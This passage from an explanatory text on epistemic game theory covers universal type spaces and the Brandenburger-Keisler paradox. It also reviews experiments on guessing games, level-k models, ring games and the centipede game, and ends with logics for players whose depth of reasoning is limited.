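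Besides rationality and the payoffs, the cautious prediction (u, l) therefore requires the players to keep some doubt, or a fallback hypothesis, about choices they do not expect.

### Can a model contain every belief?

For ordinary probabilities, a model that contains every belief does exist. A universal type space is one into which every other type space maps in exactly one way that preserves the players' beliefs. If T_A and T_B are Ann's and Bob's sets of types, it satisfies two equations:

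T_A ≅ Δ(S_B × T_B) and T_B ≅ Δ(S_A × T_A).

Ann's types correspond one-to-one with the probability distributions over Bob's strategies and types. This correspondence is possible, despite its apparent circularity, because an infinite space can have exactly as many probability distributions as it has points. *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* (Abramsky and Zvesper, 2010) credits Aviad Heifetz and Dov Samet with the first construction that assumes only which events have probabilities, without a notion of closeness between types.

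No possible-world model can include every belief the players could hold if Ann and Bob each have at least two strategies. In these models, a belief is the set of states that a player considers possible, so Ann would need a type for every non-empty set of Bob's states, and Bob would need the same for Ann's. Cantor's theorem says that a set has more subsets than elements, so each player would need more types than the other, which is impossible.

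Partition models allow fewer beliefs, but Heifetz and Samet proved in 1998 that there is no universal partition model either. This is because any finite number of levels of knowledge may leave some of what a player knows undetermined. Suppose that for every number n, Bob considers it possible that mutual belief in some event holds up to level n. He may still either consider common belief in the event possible or rule it out. If his beliefs are probabilities, the finite levels settle this, because the probability he assigns to common belief is the limit, as n grows, of the probability he assigns to mutual belief up to level n.

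A complete type structure has a type for every belief about the types in the structure, but it may still lack some belief hierarchies, so it need not be universal. *Cautious Belief and Iterated Admissibility* uses this to explain the example by Friedenberg and Keisler mentioned earlier, where common belief in rationality fails throughout a complete structure. Friedenberg proved in 2010 that a complete structure contains every hierarchy if its type sets are compact and beliefs vary continuously with types.

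### The Brandenburger-Keisler paradox

Cantor's theorem rules out a type for every set of states, but perhaps players need only the sets that someone could describe. A language with countably many formulas can define only countably many sets, so counting no longer rules out a complete model. Brandenburger and Keisler, in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*, show that a different obstacle remains. The following beliefs are impossible:

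Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

Here a player's assumption is the strongest thing the player believes. If Bob assumes a set of Ann's states, he considers all the states in that set possible and no others. If he only believes it, he still rules out every state outside the set, but he may also rule out some inside it.

Ann believes Bob assumes that she believes his assumption is wrong. If she does believe it is wrong, then in her view his assumption is right, so she does not believe it is wrong. But if she does not believe it is wrong, then his assumption, as she understands it, is false, so she should believe it is wrong.

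This informal version moves quickly between what is true of Ann and what she believes about herself. Abramsky and Zvesper give a short proof that avoids this. Let D be the set of Ann's states in which she believes that Bob is wrong about her. More precisely, a state a is in D if Bob considers a impossible in every state of his that Ann considers possible at a. Suppose that in some state a*, Ann considers at least one of Bob's states possible and believes that Bob assumes D.

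1. If a* is in D, take any state of Bob's that Ann considers possible. He assumes D there, so he considers a* possible. By the definition of D, a* is then not in D.
2. If a* is not in D, Ann considers possible some state of Bob's in which he considers a* possible. He assumes D there, so he considers only states in D possible. Hence a* is in D.

Both cases are contradictory, so no such state exists. The argument has the same form as Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, but involves two people. *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026) analyses it as a case of an unbelievable formula and states a version for longer chains of players.

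The theorem shows that every belief model has a non-empty set that is definable in the model's own first-order language but that no player assumes in any state. This language can express "considers possible", "not", "and", "or", "for all" and "there is", which is enough to define D. Brandenburger and Keisler conclude that if the players can use the analyst's language, they can think about some statements that they cannot assume.

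The definition of D uses negation, since it requires that Bob not consider a state possible. The paradox disappears in a language without negation. Brandenburger and Keisler construct a topological model in which players can assume everything that such a language can define, even if it includes "believes" and "assumes".

Abramsky and Zvesper obtain a closely related model by letting players assume only closed sets in a compact space. The states outside a closed set need not form a closed set, so a player may be able to assume something but not its negation. In this model, each type corresponds to exactly one closed set of the other player's states, and building it takes only one level of belief for each whole number. They also build a model without topology, where players can consider only finitely many states possible, but this requires a second infinite series of levels after the first.

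### What to check before predicting

An observer should first check what can be predicted by strict elimination alone, because it does not depend on exact ties. If a prediction needs weak dominance, the observer should test it by changing the tied payoffs slightly. If Ann gets 0.99 from (d, l) in the two-by-two game, u strictly dominates d, and (u, l) follows without assuming that players are cautious. If she gets 1.01, d is her best response to l, and even iterated admissibility deletes nothing. An observer who cannot measure her payoffs to within a hundredth should not rely on the tie.

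If the tie is real, the observer needs evidence about what the players do when they are indifferent, or about what they would expect if their main hypothesis turned out to be false. For example, a habit of choosing the safer of two equally good options would support predicting u.

The missing beliefs in Brandenburger and Keisler's theorem rarely matter for a particular finite game. Strict elimination needs only one type for each surviving strategy, and Halpern and Pass need only finite models for iterated admissibility. A more common problem is that a model lacks some ordinary belief. An observer can detect this with the earlier test of adding types, such as types of Ann who would continue and then stop in the centipede game.

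## How well the predictions fit what people do

An observer can prove that a prediction follows from assumptions about the players' beliefs, but needs experiments to find out whether people have those beliefs. Choices alone are usually weak evidence. Suppose that in the running example Ann chooses y. She may be certain that Bob is rational and expect c. Or she may have no view about Bob and think his three columns equally likely, which makes y worth 5/3 to her and x and z worth 4/3 each. An observer could infer much about her beliefs only if she chose z, because z is rational only if she thinks r is likely enough.

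A choice that survives every round of elimination fits common belief in rationality, but often fits much weaker assumptions too. Ann's continuing in the centipede game does not survive elimination, which shows that some belief is missing, but not which one. Experimenters also control money rather than utility, so she may continue simply because she wants both players to earn more.

### Guessing two thirds of the average

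In the guessing game, each member of a group names a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. The average cannot exceed 100, so the target cannot exceed 66.7, and it makes no sense to guess above that. If everyone sees this, no one guesses above 66.7, and the target cannot exceed 44.4. Repeating the argument lowers the bound to 29.6, and so on down to 0, the only equilibrium. Each bound after the first requires one more order of belief in rationality than the bound before it. The numbers ruled out at each step are only weakly dominated, because a losing guess pays nothing however far it is from the target.

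In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) ran this version with 67 subjects in four groups. Each group played four rounds, and the winner of each round received 20 German marks, then about $13. In the first round the average guess was 36.7, so the target was about 24.5. Nobody chose 0, and 10 per cent chose numbers above 67. Almost half of the guesses were close to 33 or 22.

Players seem to have reached those two numbers by reasoning other than elimination. Someone who expects the others to guess at random expects an average of 50 and guesses 33.3. Someone who expects the others to guess 33.3 guesses 22.2. A guess of 33.3 survives two rounds of elimination, so an observer who counted rounds might conclude that the player believes the others are rational, but a player who expects random guesses need not believe this. A guess of 22 is no easier to interpret, because a player who knew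 exactly how the others would behave would have guessed about 25.

Nagel also ran sessions in which the target was four thirds of the average. No number is dominated in that version, so elimination rules out no guesses. Yet the median first guess was 66, very close to the 66.7 that one step of reasoning from 50 gives.

### Level-k and cognitive-hierarchy forecasts

Level-k models turn this pattern into a rival theory. In the simplest version, as Georganas, Healy and Weber describe it, a level-0 player chooses every action with equal probability, and a player of each higher level chooses a best response to the level just below. The running example then has these forecasts:

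| Level | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | y | l |
| 2 | x | c |
| 3 | y | l |
| 4 | x | c |

Players at the same level never coordinate. If both are at level 1 they play (y, l), and if both are at level 2 they play (x, c); either way each gets 1. If Ann is at level 1 and Bob at level 2, they play (y, c) and each gets 3.

A level-2 player is rational and is certain that the other player is rational. More generally, a level-k player has k − 1 orders of belief in rationality, but a player with those beliefs need not be level-k. If Ann is rational and believes that Bob is, she may choose x or y, whereas at level 2 she must choose x. The level-2 prediction is more precise because it also relies on an assumption about level 0, which Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Kneeland (2020), in *Two Approaches to Iterated Reasoning in Games*, call an exogenous anchor on beliefs. To compare the two approaches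 directly, they build type structures in which this anchor is the only restriction.

In the cognitive-hierarchy model, which Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong proposed in 2004, players expect the others to be a mixture of lower levels. Suppose a player in the guessing game thinks that 40 per cent of the others are at level 0 and 60 per cent at level 1. She expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, so she guesses 26.7 instead of the 22.2 she would guess if she thought they were all at level 1.

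Both models can forecast how a large group will divide its choices. According to *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning* (2025), level-k models also capture behaviour that standard equilibrium analysis misses, such as bidders' failure to consider that the winner of an auction tends to be someone who overestimated the prize (the winner's curse). Forecasting an individual is harder. Georganas and colleagues estimated the same people's levels in two families of games and found no correlation between their levels in one family and in the other, so a person's level in one game is a poor guide to what they will do in a different kind of game.

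### Changing a distant player's payoffs

In *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality*, Kneeland (2015) designed games that reveal more about higher-order beliefs. Four players form a ring, and each player's payoff depends on the action of the player before them, with player 4 coming before player 1. The game has two versions, which differ only in player 1's payoffs. Whatever player 4 does, player 1's best action is a in the first version and c in the second.

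These are player 2's payoffs in both versions, with player 2 choosing the row:

| | Player 1 chooses a | Player 1 chooses b | Player 1 chooses c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 20 | 14 | 8 |
| **b** | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| **c** | 0 | 16 | 16 |

If player 2 believes that player 1 is rational, player 2 chooses a in the first version and b in the second. Player 3 should respond to that switch, and player 4 to player 3's:

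| Role | First version | Second version | Belief in rationality needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | a | c | none |
| Player 2 | a | b | first-order |
| Player 3 | b | a | second-order |
| Player 4 | a | c | third-order |

Players 2, 3 and 4 have the same payoffs in both versions. Someone in player 4's position has grounds to switch only if they reason all the way round to player 1. Kneeland assumes that people whose reasoning stops earlier make the same choice in both versions.

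Each of the 80 subjects played both versions in all four roles, without learning what anyone else chose. Kneeland estimates that 93 per cent were rational, 71 per cent were also certain that others were rational, 44 per cent held second-order beliefs as well, and 22 per cent held beliefs of at least third order. With four players, the design cannot distinguish third-order belief from common belief.

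Even here, a player 2 who makes the predicted switch may not be certain that player 1 is rational. Friedenberg, Kets and Kneeland (2016) calculate in *Bounded Reasoning* that player 2 might switch while believing that the probability of player 1 being rational is only slightly above 2/7, depending on what player 2 expects an irrational player 1 to do. The shares therefore measure how many people act as if they held these beliefs.

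### Students and chess players in the centipede game

Backward induction predicts that the first player in a centipede game will stop at once. In 1992 Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey reported experiments with American college students, who took turns either taking the larger of two piles of money or passing, which doubled both piles. The piles began at $0.40 and $0.10. The first player took the money immediately in 7 per cent of the four-move games and 1 per cent of the six-move games. When the piles were four times as large, the first player did so in 15 per cent of the four-move games.

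Passing was usually a good decision. In the four-move game, second movers who had the chance took the larger pile 38 per cent of the time, leaving the first player with $0.20. When they passed, the first player could take $1.60 on the next turn. Passing once and then taking was therefore worth about $1.07 on average, compared with $0.40 for taking immediately. A first player who expected this behaviour would have been irrational to follow the backward-induction plan.

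About a quarter of the players who reached the last move also passed, taking $1.60 instead of $3.20 and leaving the other player with $6.40. This contradicts even the first step of backward induction if players care only about their own money. McKelvey and Palfrey explained the results partly by supposing that a small share of players are altruists. Selfish players then have a reason to pass early, because the opponent might be an altruist or might take them for one.

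Chess players have practice at reasoning backwards. In 2009 Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported that 69 per cent of the chess players they recruited at tournaments stopped at the first move of the centipede game, including every grandmaster. In their laboratory experiment, students stopped immediately in about 3 per cent of games against other students and about 30 per cent against chess players. The students' reasoning ability was the same in both cases, so their expectations of their opponents must have mattered.

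Steven Levitt, John List and Sally Sadoff could not reproduce the tournament result in an experiment published in 2011. Only 3.9 per cent of their chess players stopped at the first move of the centipede game, and none of the 16 grandmasters did. The same players also played a race to 100, in which two players take turns adding a number from a fixed range to a running total, and whoever reaches 100 wins. If the range is 1 to 9, a player who reaches 90 can always win, and so can one who reaches 80, 70 and so on. Many of the chess players worked this out, but their success in the race did not predict whether they stopped early in the centipede game.

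The race is a cleaner test of backward reasoning because a player in a winning position doesn't have to rely on the opponent being rational. Together, the two chess experiments make it hard to treat immediate stopping as a measure of skill, but they don't explain why one group of chess players stopped so much more often than the other.

Counting the rounds of elimination that a player's strategy survives in such games may understate the player's order of belief in rationality. Brandenburger, Danieli and Friedenberg show that a strategy can fit rationality and m − 1 orders of strong belief in rationality but fail to survive m rounds of the corresponding elimination procedure. They find that this matters for interpreting data from the centipede game and from a Prisoner's Dilemma played three times.

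### Limited ability or doubt about others?

People may stop after a few steps of reasoning because they cannot follow a thought such as "she thinks that I think that she thinks", or because they follow it easily but doubt that the other person is rational. Outside the laboratory, people with more time or higher stakes might overcome a limit on ability, but two executives who have watched each other make bad decisions would still doubt each other's rationality.

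Friedenberg and colleagues looked in Kneeland's data for signs that players doubted each other's rationality. Suppose player 2 thinks that player 1 is 80 per cent likely to be rational and 20 per cent likely to choose an action because it might pay a lucky 6. In the first version of the game, the lucky action is c, and player 2 expects 17.6 from a, 16.4 from b and 3.2 from c. In the second version, the lucky action is b, and player 2 expects 9.2 from a, 14.8 from b and 16 from c. Player 2 therefore chooses a in the first version and c in the second.

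Certainty about player 1's rationality would not produce this pattern. But player 2 switched when player 1's payoffs changed, and someone who thought player 1 had no method of choosing would have had no reason to switch. So player 2 must have thought about how player 1 chooses. Of the 74 subjects whom Friedenberg and colleagues could classify in this way, 23 carried their reasoning about other people's methods further than their belief in other people's rationality.

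Friedenberg and Kneeland (2023), in *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?*, tested this directly in a new experiment with 295 undergraduates, who played ring games online with four actions per role. Subjects had to spend at least 90 seconds on each game and earned £15 on average, plus a completion fee. At least 60 per cent of the subjects who could be classified showed a gap like the one above, so limited ability does not explain where these subjects' belief in rationality stopped. The estimate is cautious because Friedenberg and Kneeland assumed that each subject had the most belief in rationality, and did the least reasoning about methods, that fits the subject's choices.

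Friedenberg and Kneeland also propose a model of what the doubters expect. Each player gives some probability to the other being rational and the rest to the other following a simple rule of thumb, such as choosing the action with the highest possible payoff, the highest minimum payoff or the largest sum of payoffs. The choices of 88 per cent of subjects fit this model. Subjects with a gap earned more on average than those without one, so their doubts may have been sensible.

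Another way to remove doubt is to have people play against themselves. In an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, people played ring games both against other workers and against their own choices in the other roles. About three quarters of the level-k players reasoned no further against themselves than against others, which suggests that their reasoning was limited by their ability.

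The two results conflict less than they seem to. Friedenberg and Kneeland count any method that depends on payoffs, so someone who expects the others to follow a rule of thumb can show a gap even if they cannot work through a long chain of best responses. The self-play experiment tests how far people carry out such a chain. Several experiments have also found that people reason further against more sophisticated opponents, but this does not settle the matter because, as Friedenberg and colleagues point out, people may simply be making more effort.

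### Newer estimates

The 2023 experiment also found less belief in rationality than Kneeland had. The first column below gives Kneeland's estimates. The other two columns show both experiments under one stricter rule, which counts a subject at a given order only if every choice up to that order matches the prediction exactly.

| Share of all subjects | Kneeland | Kneeland's data, stricter rule | Friedenberg and Kneeland |
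|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 93% | 94% | 91% |
| Also first-order belief | 71% | 71% | 46% |
| Also second-order belief | 44% | 40% | 17% |
| Also at least third-order belief | 22% | 16% | 15% |

The experiments used different games and groups of people, so the fall from 71 to 46 per cent need not mean that the students of 2023 trusted one another less. The game itself can change the result. Friedenberg and Kneeland gave half of their subjects a second ring game that was equivalent to the first for players with common belief in rationality. In one game 16 of 147 subjects reached the highest order, compared with 28 of 148 in the other. Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2021) warn that such effects can invalidate a measured order of rationality, and propose a class of ring games designed to avoid them.

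Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland (2025), in *Magic Mirror on the Wall, Who Is the Smartest One of All?*, question whether players always believe they can model their opponent's reasoning, as level-k and cognitive-hierarchy models assume. A player may instead think the opponent is cleverer and hard to predict. The study's 235 participants put a value on playing each of several games, once against an undergraduate and once against a doctoral student in economics. Believing that the opponent is rational helps to predict the opponent's choice in one game but not in another.

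Under the standard models, every participant should value the second game more, but in 54.9 per cent of cases participants valued the predictable game at least as much. The figure stayed above 50 per cent when Halevy and colleagues removed participants whose valuations suggested other explanations, such as a liking for small games. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, participants who preferred the predictable game against both opponents valued its advantage less when they faced the doctoral student, although a cleverer opponent should be harder to predict in the second game.

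### Logics for players of limited depth

In the epistemic logics in earlier sections, players know every consequence of what they know, however deeply the beliefs nest. In *Depth-bounded Epistemic Logic*, Arthaud and Rinard (2023) limit this knowledge by giving each player a depth at each world. "Bob chooses l" has depth 0, "Ann knows that Bob chooses l" has depth 1, and each further layer of knowledge adds 1. A player knows a formula only if it holds at every world the player considers possible and its depth does not exceed the player's depth.

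The axioms change accordingly. Necessitation, for instance, now gives a player knowledge of a provable formula φ only if the player is deep enough:

P_a^d(φ) → K_a φ,

where d(φ) is the depth of φ and P_a^d means that player a has a depth of at least d. Because P_a^d is itself a formula, players can know, or fail to know, how deep they and the others are. Testing whether a formula is satisfiable remains PSPACE-complete for two or more players, so the limit on depth does not make the test easier in the worst case.

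A well-known puzzle shows why it matters how deeply people reason about what others know. Several children have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the others' foreheads but not their own. Someone announces that at least one child is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether any of them knows if they are muddy. If two are muddy, each of them sees one muddy child, who would answer at once if no one else were muddy. When that child stays silent, each concludes that their own forehead must be muddy too.

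Arthaud and Rinard prove that, when there are k muddy children, a child must have a depth of at least k − 1, and know it, to solve the puzzle. These conditions are sufficient if the child also knows that another child has a depth of at least k − 2, and so on down the chain. A child who is deep enough but unsure about the others cannot tell whether to infer anything from their silence. The logic can thus represent both sides of the dispute over ability and doubt, with ability as a player's depth and doubt as uncertainty about the depth of others.

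Listening to an announcement also uses up depth in this logic, and players who are too shallow to understand it learn nothing from it. In the earlier process, the players repeatedly announce that they are rational. If the formula for rationality has depth 1, a player of depth 2 can understand two announcements but not a third. Two are just enough in the running example, where the second announcement removes z.

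Mamoru Kaneko and Nobu-Yuki Suzuki had earlier limited nested beliefs in their logic of shallow depths, which specifies which chains of players may appear in a belief. If the chain Ann–Bob is allowed but Ann–Bob–Ann is not, Ann can think about what Bob believes, but not about what he believes she believes. A second set of chains specifies where players can also draw conclusions on one another's behalf. These limits are the same at every world, and players cannot reason about them, so the logic is better at representing a player's limited ability than a player's doubt about someone else's ability.

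### Where the predictions hold

The best-supported prediction is that people avoid strictly dominated actions when the payoffs are clear and their choice does not affect anyone they care about. More than 90 per cent of subjects did so in both ring-game experiments. In those experiments, predictions that assume one order of belief in rationality fit about 50 to 70 per cent of subjects, and predictions that assume three orders fit only about one in five or six.

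How well a prediction does also depends on what a mistaken belief would cost. Friedenberg and colleagues use a game in which Bob's action L is strictly dominated by R. Ann's payoffs are:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **up** | 10 | 0 |
| **down** | x | 10 |

Elimination predicts down whenever x is below 10. But when x is 9, down is best as long as Ann thinks R is at least 1/11 likely, and when x is −90, she must think R is at least 10/11 likely. In the first case, an observer can predict down with some confidence even if Ann has serious doubts about Bob. In the second, a small doubt is enough for up to be the better choice.

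Repetition can bring people closer to equilibrium. In Nagel's four groups with a target of two thirds, the median guess fell from between 28 and 35 in the first round to between 3 and 10 in the fourth. With a target of four thirds, 68 per cent of the subjects chose 100, one of the equilibria, in the last round. But the typical depth of reasoning did not grow. Guesses still clustered around two steps of reasoning from the previous round's average, and Nagel explains the movement better by supposing that people corrected their last mistake. An equilibrium forecast can therefore succeed in a familiar, repeated game even when the players did not reach the equilibrium by reasoning.
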